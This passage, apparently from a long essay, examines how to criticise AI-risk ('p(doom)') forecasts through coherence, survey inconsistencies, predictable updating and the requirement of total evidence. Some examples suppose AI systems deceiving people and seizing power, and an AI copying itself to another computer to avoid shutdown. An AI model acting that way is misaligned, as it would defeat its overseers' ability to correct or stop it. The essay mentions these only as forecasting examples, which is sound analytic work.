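One awkward feature of these measures is that the opponent uses only the most profitable contradiction. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) gives the example of a bookmaker who assigns 60%, 70% and 20% to three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The total is 150%, but the opponent does best by ignoring the 20% and betting only on the other two, for a profit of 3/7 of the money set aside. If the bookmaker instead gave 50% to each outcome, the total would still be 150%, but the best profit would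 be only 1/3. A second contradiction of equal size elsewhere in a person's beliefs would not change the measured rate.

The guaranteed loss can understate how incoherent a very low p(doom) is. Someone who gives a 10% chance to advanced AI and a 10% chance to catastrophe if it arrives is committed to at least 1% overall. If they state a p(doom) of 0.01%, their guaranteed loss on a £100 ticket is 99p, about a quarter of the earlier forecaster's £4. Yet their stated number is at least a hundred times too low, while hers was too low by less than a third. A critic of a very low figure should therefore look at the ratio between the stated and implied probabilities as well as the difference.

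Nobody is perfectly coherent, since that would require giving a probability of 1 to every logical truth. As *Settling the Unsettled* observes, most people give something like 50% to a mathematical theorem that has no proof yet, and this is not foolish. Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that reducing incoherence is worthwhile even for people who will never eliminate it, because less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. On this view, correcting a p(doom) is worthwhile even if the forecaster's other inconsistencies remain. Her mistake is also far easier to correct than an opinion about an unproven theorem, because she only has to multiply two numbers.

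### Which number has to change

A forecaster who fails this test can't keep all three numbers, but she can choose which to change. If she keeps the 70% chance of advanced AI by 2050 and the 20% risk of catastrophe given advanced AI, her p(doom) has to rise from 10% to at least 14%. If she keeps the 70% and the 10%, the risk given advanced AI can be at most 14.3%. If she keeps the 20% and the 10%, the chance of advanced AI by 2050 can be at most 50%. So a critic can't use the contradiction to prove that her p(doom) is too low, because she may instead have overestimated how fast AI will progress.

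Moving to the nearest coherent set of probabilities may not be the right way to resolve the incoherence. In the accuracy example, that set was 12% and 12%, which leaves no probability for a catastrophe without advanced AI, and she may never have meant to rule that out. Which set is nearest can also depend on the measure of accuracy.

The nearest coherent set of probabilities can be a bad correction. In Konek's coin example, the man who gives 20% to heads and 20% to tails knows that the coin lands heads one time in five. The sensible correction is to keep the 20% for heads and raise tails to 80%. The nearest coherent set is 50% and 50%, which contradicts what he knows, although each step towards it makes him more accurate in the worst case and less open to a Dutch book.

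The mistaken repair could also cost him money. Suppose he can choose between an option that pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and one that pays −1 for heads and 6 for tails. At his original 20% for heads, he picks the second, which is worth 4.6 on average. After moving to 50%, he picks the first, which is worth only 3.8 on average if the chance of heads is 20%.

If the forecaster has studied AI progress for years but picked up the 10% from a headline, she should change the 10% and leave the other numbers alone. If the 10% is her considered judgement and she made up the 70% on the spot, she should change the 70%. The choice depends on the evidence behind each number, which coherence doesn't measure.

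She may also have an innocent explanation. The figures don't conflict if the 20% was the chance of a catastrophe at any time after advanced AI arrives and the 10% was the chance of one by 2050. They also don't conflict if the 10% takes account of what other people think, as Hinton's lower figure did, while the 70% and 20% are her own impressions. The critic can then ask her to give all three with the same time limit and the same allowance for other people's views. Researchers have asked the same people about AI risk in different ways and found contradictions that are harder to explain away.

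Incoherence counts against a forecast more than coherence counts in its favor. Konek points out that conspiracy theorists and superforecasters may both be perfectly coherent, and so immune to Dutch books, but the superforecasters' credences are much better guides to action.

A forecaster can easily make a very low estimate consistent with their other probabilities. The donor who bet against Colbourn guessed that the annual risk of extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million. In the discussion that followed, the donor gave a 0.1% chance that the world economy would grow by at least 30% in a single year by 2027, and a 0.01% chance of human extinction if it did. Those multiply to one in ten million, but the donor had chosen them to be consistent with the original estimate, and anyone can do the same for any p(doom). A commenter who found the donor's confidence surprising objected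 to the starting point rather than the multiplication, saying that how long mammal species usually last has little to do with the risk from AI.

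## Inconsistent answers in surveys and tournaments

Researchers have found contradictions in real people's answers similar to those of the fictional forecaster who gave 70%, 20% and 10%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported some in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In autumn 2023, they surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, asking for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw only one of three wordings of the question.

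| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The third wording asks about losing control of advanced AI, which is one way future AI advances could cause the outcome, so nobody can coherently give it a higher probability than the first. Yet its median is 10%, compared with 5% for the first. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, with about 150 people answering each question.

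This doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent, because different people answered the two questions. Someone who gave 10% for losing control might have given 15% for AI advances in general. A few different answers could also have changed the gap between the medians. Respondents favour round numbers, and 51.4% of the 661 answered 10% or more. If ten of those had answered 5%, the median would have dropped below 10%.

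The gap of 3.2 percentage points between the means is harder to dismiss. The organisers assigned the wordings at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, so the two groups should have held similar views. The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, calculated from the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. The third wording probably raised people's answers, perhaps because it names a mechanism and so makes the catastrophe easier to imagine.

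Every respondent was asked to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. Almost the same people answered the three extinction questions, and the mean answer across all three was about 16.6%. Some of them must therefore have given extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than extremely bad outcomes of all kinds.

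The discrepancy might be excusable. A respondent could think of disempowerment as merely bad, or expect a catastrophe from AI that cannot do every task. Having to divide 100% among several outcomes may also have lowered the probability respondents gave the worst one. Both medians are about 5%, and Grace and colleagues describe the extinction answers as mostly consistent, so the discrepancy comes mainly from people who gave high numbers.

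### Every task and every occupation

The survey's dates for advanced AI are far more inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked 774 respondents the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

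The two questions weren't quite parallel. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem more distant. Grace and colleagues don't know which difference mattered.

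The answer format also affected the forecasts. A random half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and the other half gave dates for fixed probabilities, such as 50%. Someone with a settled view could answer either question from the same probability curve. But the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines that can do every task was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second.

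These differences affect any p(doom) that depends on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose someone adopts the survey's dates and thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives by 2050. Under the forecast for tasks, the chance of arrival by then is slightly more than 50%, so the risk is at least 10%. The forecast for occupations reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116, so the risk is between 2% and 10%.

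### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People answering a survey may spend only a minute on each question, but participants in the XPT had months. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 32 AI experts, forecast dozens of events. They worked first alone, then in teams, and later exchanged arguments with other teams. The organisers paid them for explanations that their teammates found useful and for accuracy, judged by reciprocal scoring on the distant questions.

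Hadshar gives these median probabilities in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Extinction here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
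| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The medians are coherent, since they rise with later deadlines and are always lower for extinction than for catastrophe. But they don't show outlying answers, such as the 10% that one superforecaster gave for extinction by 2030, according to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. One participant recalled seeing people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is incoherent for any event.

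A survey after the tournament asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%. The same respondents' median for extinction by AI without that assumption had been 0.225%, so Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters more than quadruple their estimates if AGI arrives. By the law of total probability, the two figures are consistent only if the chance of AGI by 2070 is 22.5% or less.

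But the follow-up question didn't mention AI as the cause. Read literally, it asked about extinction from any cause, and the superforecasters' median for that by 2100 was already 1%. On that reading, AGI makes no difference to their estimate. Participants may well have understood the question as Hadshar does, but nobody can tell from the numbers. Medians are also awkward to test for consistency, because different people can give the median answer to each question, so a group's medians can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent.

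Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. So the groups' disagreement isn't the result of a hasty reading of the question.

### Two per cent or one in thirty million

The XPT's organisers also asked 912 college graduates the extinction questions. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI. Both medians fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

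The organisers then tried another method on the same sample. They showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million, and for extinction by AI it was 1 in 30 million. Some accounts of the experiment cite the figure for any cause, and others cite the figure for AI.

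The median for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. When asked for a percentage, they may write 1% or 2% to mean "very unlikely". Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant 0%, she said no, maybe 15%.

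The second set of answers also has problems. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the examples, several people picked the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was tiny. A probability of 1 in 15 million is also very low for extinction from all causes combined. The chance of another dinosaur-killing asteroid between 2022 and 2100 is about 1 in 850,000. A person who gives 1 in 15 million must therefore think that such an impact would have less than a 6% chance of killing everyone, even if nuclear war, pandemics and AI pose no risk.

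Neither median is a very reliable measure of what the public believes. Lightning deaths aren't evidence about AI, so many respondents must have either misreported their belief at least once or had no belief definite enough to report. The experiment introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format together, so it can't show which did more to change the answers.

In September 2024 Karger said that the institute hadn't yet tried this on experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers would be less affected, because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect would still matter. If odds and examples lowered the AI experts' 3% by only a factor of a hundred, the result would be 0.03%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts may also have been anchored by the XPT's background material, which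 listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5%.

### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

If people who give more coherent answers also tend to be more accurate, a critic could use these contradictions to learn something about a forecast's accuracy before the outcome is known. Researchers have looked for this connection on questions whose answers can be checked. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013, *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*) weighted each person's answers in a group forecast by how coherent they were.

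Suppose one forecaster gives a candidate a 30% chance of winning and a 70% chance of losing, while another gives 60% to each. A researcher can change the second forecaster's answers to the nearest pair that adds up to 100%, which is 50% and 50%, and then give that forecaster half the weight of the first. The group's estimate of the candidate's chance of winning is then about 37%, whereas averaging the original answers gives 45%.

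By the accuracy argument, replacing two inconsistent answers with the nearest coherent pair always reduces their total squared error. Whether it helps to give coherent people more weight depends on whether they know more, which has to be tested. Results from US presidential elections, general-knowledge questions and reasoning puzzles suggest that they often do, or at least that they answer more carefully. Weighting by coherence doesn't require a track record, which makes it attractive for questions like p(doom).

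Extending this reasoning from elections to AI is a big step, though. A careful person can find out a good deal about an election, and someone who doesn't notice that 60% and 60% add up to 120% probably hasn't been careful. Careful people can find out much less about AI catastrophe. The XPT illustrates the difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups' median probabilities of AI extinction by 2100 are also coherent, yet they differ by a factor of eight.

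Skill at predicting other participants' answers separates people a little more. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, and 0.24% among the best fifth of AI experts, which was just five people. Superforecasters as a group beat the experts because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social circle who talk about forecasts a lot.

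Karger suggests choosing between percentages and odds by asking people about rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from bee stings, and seeing which method gives better answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that the method matters. If odds with examples give better answers, that will be a good reason to use them for other rare events. But people disagree about whether AI catastrophe is a rare event, and a method that corrects overestimates of deaths from bee stings might lead people to underestimate something with a real probability of 10%.

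### Noise, wording or an empty number

Random noise in people's answers explains many individual slips, but it mostly cancels out in a large sample, so it wouldn't make a median fall by a factor of 600,000. Differences between people don't explain the fall either, since the same sample answered both times.

A difference in wording is a better defence, because a new wording often describes a different event. In a later project at Karger's institute, people sceptical of AI risk gave a 0.1% chance of extinction by AI by 2100. They also gave a 30% chance that, within 1,000 years, AI would cause either extinction or a collapse that halved the population and badly damaged human wellbeing. The second figure is 300 times the first, but the two are consistent. Wording may also account for part of the gap between tasks and occupations, but not for the graduates' answers, which were about the same event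 with the same deadline.

A number that depends so much on its scale can be criticized for measuring little. That criticism seems right about the level of the graduates' estimates, and nobody should cite their 2% as the public's view of the risk. But the ratio between their answers hardly changed. They rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as extinction by AI when answering in percentages, and twice as likely when answering in odds. People seem to have had a rough sense of how much of the danger comes from AI, but no firm idea of how large the danger is.

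Other research gives some reason to take the ratios more seriously than the levels. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan et al., 2019) cites evidence that estimates improve when people judge how likely one thing is relative to another and researchers derive the probabilities from those judgments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people in the XPT who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pandemics and nuclear weapons. They may believe that the world is fragile, or they may use the upper part of the scale for everything. If they use the scale that way, comparing a person's AI figure with their own figure for nuclear war is more informative than comparing it with someone else's AI figure.

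These results don't show that Hubinger's or Hinton's estimates are unreliable, since neither was considering the question for the first time, as the graduates were. A critic can still try the experiment on them, and they can try it on themselves. A 10% chance is a little less than the chance of three heads in a row with a fair coin, and 1 in 30 million is about the chance of twenty-five. Someone who says 10% should be able to say whether AI killing everyone seems more likely to them than four heads in a row. If they hesitate there, and again at five and six, they could just as well have said 2%.

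## Changes of mind that could have been foreseen

A person's probabilities can be consistent with one another today and still conflict with the ones they expect to hold later. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% but feels sure that the next generation of AI models will alarm them enough to raise their estimate to 20%. If they trust the judgement they will make then, they should say 20% now.

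### Today's credence is an average of later ones

The general rule is that today's credence must equal the average of the credences a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. It follows from the law of total probability. Let C be the catastrophe, and suppose that by next year the person will have seen exactly one of two pieces of news, E or F. Then

P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(F) × P(C given F).

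Someone who updates on news by the rules of probability will have credence P(C given E) after seeing E and P(C given F) after seeing F. So the right-hand side is the average of their possible later credences, and more kinds of news only add terms to it.

The rule allows a change in one direction to be much more likely than a change in the other, as long as the possible changes average out to zero. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives an example in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure who won an election is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly become more confident, but only by one percentage point. There is also a 1% chance that their confidence will fall by 99 points, so the average change is zero.

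Since a credence can't fall below zero, there is also a limit on how likely a large rise can be. Somebody at 1% who gave themselves a 60% chance of reaching 2% would have an average future credence of at least 1.2%, which is above their current 1% and so breaks the rule. In general, nobody should give more than a one in x chance to their credence becoming x times as large. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, a figure he later called too generous. Carlsmith calculates that someone with that credence can give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that takes them to 0.2%. The same limit applies to falls from a very high credence. Yampolskiy's 99.999999% leaves a one in a hundred million chance of survival, so he can give at most a one in a million chance to ever coming down to 99%.

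### Worry that arrives with each new model

Carlsmith wrote his essay a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about AI whenever a better model came out, even though better models were predictable. In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then two generations away, will be "scary smart", and would put doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their p(doom) should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But if they imagine the frightening model only vaguely, they may guess that it would raise their p(doom) to just 20%, and so answer 18%. When the model turns out to be scary smart, as they thought likely, their estimate jumps to 50% because they misjudged how they would react to it.

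Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he published a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070, along with a 65% probability that somebody would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if such AI exists. When he pictured facing machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more scared than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. To be consistent with that estimate, he should have thought such a large increase less than 50% likely.

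He blames a gap between what people accept in the abstract and what feels real to them. In April 2023 he read a paper about an experiment in which 25 AI agents in a simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, even though a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to seeing an experiment like that.

A critic can apply the rule to sceptics who name the evidence they are waiting for. Suppose someone puts the probability of AI catastrophe below 0.1% until the argument for it appears in a journal such as *Nature*. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise their probability above 1%, their probability should already be above 0.1%.

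Some people should expect to become more worried, though. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. A mile ahead there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. Your chance of dying is 8%, and you can predict that it will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears. Similarly, someone whose 14% p(doom) comes entirely from a 70% chance of advanced AI and a 20% risk if it arrives can expect to reach 20% as advanced AI becomes certain. If they jump to 50% instead, either they have learned something surprising about how dangerous it is, or their 20% was too low.

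### Measuring too much movement

A critic usually doesn't know what somebody expected to think later. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a test that needs only a record of the person's credences over time. The test compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in credence, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a person's credence always equals the credence they expect to have later, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, become more certain.

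The proof is short. If a credence moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The person already knows p, and the average of q has to equal p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Consider someone whose p(doom) goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, and up to 30% again.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
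|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| 30% to 10% | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.24 |

This person has changed their mind three times and ended up less certain than they began, but one such record is weak evidence of a fault. Someone at 10% can have up to a one in three chance of moving to 30%, if the alternative is dropping to zero. Someone at 30% can have up to a seven in nine chance of returning to 10%, if the alternative is rising to 100%. A person who handles evidence perfectly could therefore go from 10% to 30%, back to 10% and up to 30% again with probability 7/81, or about one time in twelve. For a stream that starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin's bound for a single record requires total movement (the sum of squared changes) above 1.64, or about forty swings of this size, before a critic can reject good updating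 with 95% confidence.

Many records are much stronger evidence than one, because the excess should average out to zero. If ten people moved like this on ten unrelated questions, the chance of ten perfect reasoners doing the same would be at most about two in a hundred billion. The questions have to be unrelated because ten people who revise their p(doom) after reading the same news are closer to one record than to ten. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 25 records like the one in the table.

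They applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and those who changed their credences a lot on one event tended to do so on others. Careless reporting could produce some excess, but it would explain this much only if people who believed 50% reported figures scattered across a range almost 50 points wide. The excess seems to be far larger for wage expectations. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that movement in a US survey was 518% of the fall in uncertainty.

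The test mainly detects credences that keep drifting back towards 50%. It is poor at catching a steady drift in one direction, which is what Carlsmith worries about. Someone who climbs from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points has an excess of only 0.08, a third of the total in the table. The one in x limit is more useful there, because a person at 10% should have thought there was at most a one in nine chance of ever reaching 90%, however many steps it took.

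### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

Most of the well-documented recent revisions are to forecasts of how soon powerful AI will arrive and how large its effects will be, and many people's p(doom) depends on those forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

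Averages like these should obey the same rule as probabilities, so nobody on the panel should have expected their own average to rise. But everyone saw the same nine months of AI progress, and a single surprise could have moved them all together. The large individual changes were fairly balanced, with 15% of participants rising by more than a point and 11% falling by more than a point. None of this suggests a fault. The superforecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress would be more troubling. In the XPT they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. A forecaster can be surprised once by fast progress without being at fault, but after several such surprises they should expect faster progress.

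The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast more. In 2025 he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the description of his interview on the Limitless Podcast. Patel (2026) explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier this year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could happen as early as next year.

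Patel never published a probability for 2030, so nobody can check how much his view changed. If he went from 20% to 80%, he should have given at most a one in four chance to ever becoming that confident, so the change alone would be weak grounds for criticism. His reasons are more revealing. Some were new results, such as an AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He could have become more confident earlier only if he had expected results like that. Another reason was the argument that AI companies care about what works more than about new theory, so models that are good at well-defined problems could speed up AI research even without the learning abilities they lack. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he had spent a year and a half arguing that those missing abilities hold models back.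 He could probably have thought of the counter-argument before the mathematics results came in.

Three days before Patel's essay, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also changed its mind. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the group's dates became slightly earlier again. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of these forecasters, had previously given that a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

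Three moves in one direction in a year are weak grounds for suspicion, because someone whose dates were equally likely to move either way would see three in a row about one time in four. In 2025, the group had also moved its dates later. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that the April dates fell between the original ones and those from the end of 2025. The November evidence, which Lifland and colleagues called "very unexpected", was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Patel cites the same work, so the two changes of mind are partly a response to the same news.

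The rule doesn't apply to median dates, so critics should be careful with them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to 2028 and 40% to 2040, and will find out next year which is right. Their median is 2028 now and can only stay there or move later, but they have made no mistake. The rule does apply to their average date, which is late 2032, and to the probability that something happens by a fixed date. Longterm Wiki notes that several newspapers compared the AI Futures Project's old most likely year with its newer medians, which exaggerated the change.

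A forecaster's number can also change because the question has changed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now gives a 50% chance that things end disastrously if companies press ahead as fast as they can. The better comparison is with the roughly 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that made no effort to prevent an AI takeover. Comparing it with the 22% he gave that year for an AI takeover makes it look like a big rise.

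### A fault or a run of surprises

Repeatedly revising a probability in one direction is not a fault if the forecaster could have moved a long way in the other direction. Augenblick and Rabin's example is a politician who will win the election unless he makes a gaffe. With three days left and a 25% chance of a gaffe each day, a good forecaster would start a little above 40% and raise the probability after each day without a gaffe, because a gaffe would have lowered it to zero.

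A critic can therefore ask people who have become steadily more worried about AI what would have made them less worried, and how likely they thought it was. Possible answers include a long stall in AI progress and a reliable way to check AI systems' goals. Carlsmith recalls someone saying in 2018 that experiments could make them more worried, but only theoretical arguments could make them less worried. An experiment should raise that person's p(doom) only if a different result would have lowered it.

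Slow reactions to evidence could also lead someone to raise their probability repeatedly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who underreacts to a major advance in AI may keep raising their probability for months as they come to see its importance, when they should have raised it further at the start.

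A foreseeable change of mind doesn't show which estimate was wrong. Carlsmith warns against lowering a new estimate to make an old one look respectable. He thinks someone who gave 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should say "oops" and give 10%. The foreseeable change is a reason to criticize the 0.1%, unless the newer estimate is an overreaction.

### Forgetting, new concepts and further thought

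The rule assumes that a person's later self will know everything they know now and reason at least as well. Carlsmith's counterexample is someone with a fear of flying who can predict that, once on board, they will think a crash much more likely. They shouldn't adopt that estimate at home. Likewise, someone who has studied the arguments about AI closely but expects to remember only the alarming headlines in two years has no reason to adopt their future p(doom) now.

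Milder forgetting happens from day to day. On some days Carlsmith can't see how things will go well, and on others the story in which AI systems deceive people and then seize power seems oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once. If so, his view on a given day depends on which part comes to mind, and an average over many days would be a better p(doom) than any single day's figure.

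New concepts are a harder exception, because the calculation needs a list of what a person might learn. In 2018 Carlsmith heard people discussing "optimization daemons", an early name for the possibility that training an AI produces a system with goals of its own. Someone who had never heard of this idea couldn't have worked out how worried it would make them, but they could still have set aside some probability for dangers and safeguards that nobody had thought of yet. Anyone who expects new concepts to be mostly alarming should already be more worried.

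People also change their minds by thinking, without new evidence. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. Under the one in x limit, they should have been almost certain they would never make that change, but it would be silly to accuse them of bad reasoning, since they never had a worked-out view of what they might think next. The AI Futures Project gave further analysis of existing data as one reason for its April revision. A commenter there rechecked their own numbers, moved to slightly later dates, and admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

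Further thought can excuse a change in a stated probability that nobody could have predicted, but not changes that always go in the same direction. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for such predictable changes. Models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 reasoned about forecasting questions, moral and political opinions, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model rated how strongly each answer leaned one way as the reasoning went on. The score measures how well the starting belief predicts the change, and it should be about zero. Its name comes from the mathematical term for a sequence whose expected next value is its current one.

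The score was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step, which means that reasoning tended to move the models further in the direction they already leaned. The average was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for opinions. With a score of 0.1, two beliefs that start 50 points apart move another five points apart at each step. On the forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero were less accurate, and at around 0.04 the models did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Someone whose p(doom) rises whenever they think about it may be doing the same thing. If they trust their thinking, they should already hold the probability they expect it to lead them to.

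## Evidence the forecaster left out

A person's p(doom) can be consistent with all their other probabilities and still leave out something relevant they know. This breaks a rule that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap named the requirement of total evidence in 1950. The rule says that your credence in a claim should be its probability given all the relevant evidence you have. *The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz 2025) gives the example of an area where it rains on 20% of days, but where a falling barometer means a 95% chance of rain. Someone who has just watched the barometer fall and still gives tomorrow a 20% chance of rain is using the average for all days and ignoring the barometer.

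Coherence alone may not force this person to use the barometer, since they could stay consistent by persuading themselves that it hadn't really fallen. In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good gave a separate argument for using evidence, which Schurz reconstructs with an umbrella. Carrying one is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0. At a 20% chance of rain, carrying it is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.2 on average, so you leave it. If the barometer falls, carrying it is worth 2.8 on average, so you take it. If the barometer doesn't fall, the chance of rain is 15% and you leave the umbrella, as you would have anyway. Looking at the barometer therefore helps you if it falls and makes no difference if it doesn't. Good proved that the argument holds for any set of choices and payoffs, as long as the evidence is almost free. It also holds for forecasters who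 are paid for accuracy.

Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, doubted that people could follow the rule of considering all their evidence. You couldn't, for example, write down everything you know that bears on how long a friend will live. Suppes is right, so "you haven't considered all the evidence" is true of everyone who has ever stated a p(doom), and a critic has to say what evidence is missing.

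### What a complaint needs

The critic should name the evidence, show that the forecaster didn't use it to reach the stated probability, and estimate its likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

A forecaster might put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% without considering a report that an AI system copied itself to another computer to avoid being shut down. A critic might think there was a 60% chance of seeing such a report by now if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the forecaster's odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

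How much the report should change a forecast depends heavily on the likelihood ratio. If the report is only 1.2 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't, 10% rises to slightly less than 12%. The starting probability matters too, because a ratio of 3 raises 0.01% to only 0.03%. A critic with good evidence of danger therefore can't expect it to bring everyone to roughly the same figure.

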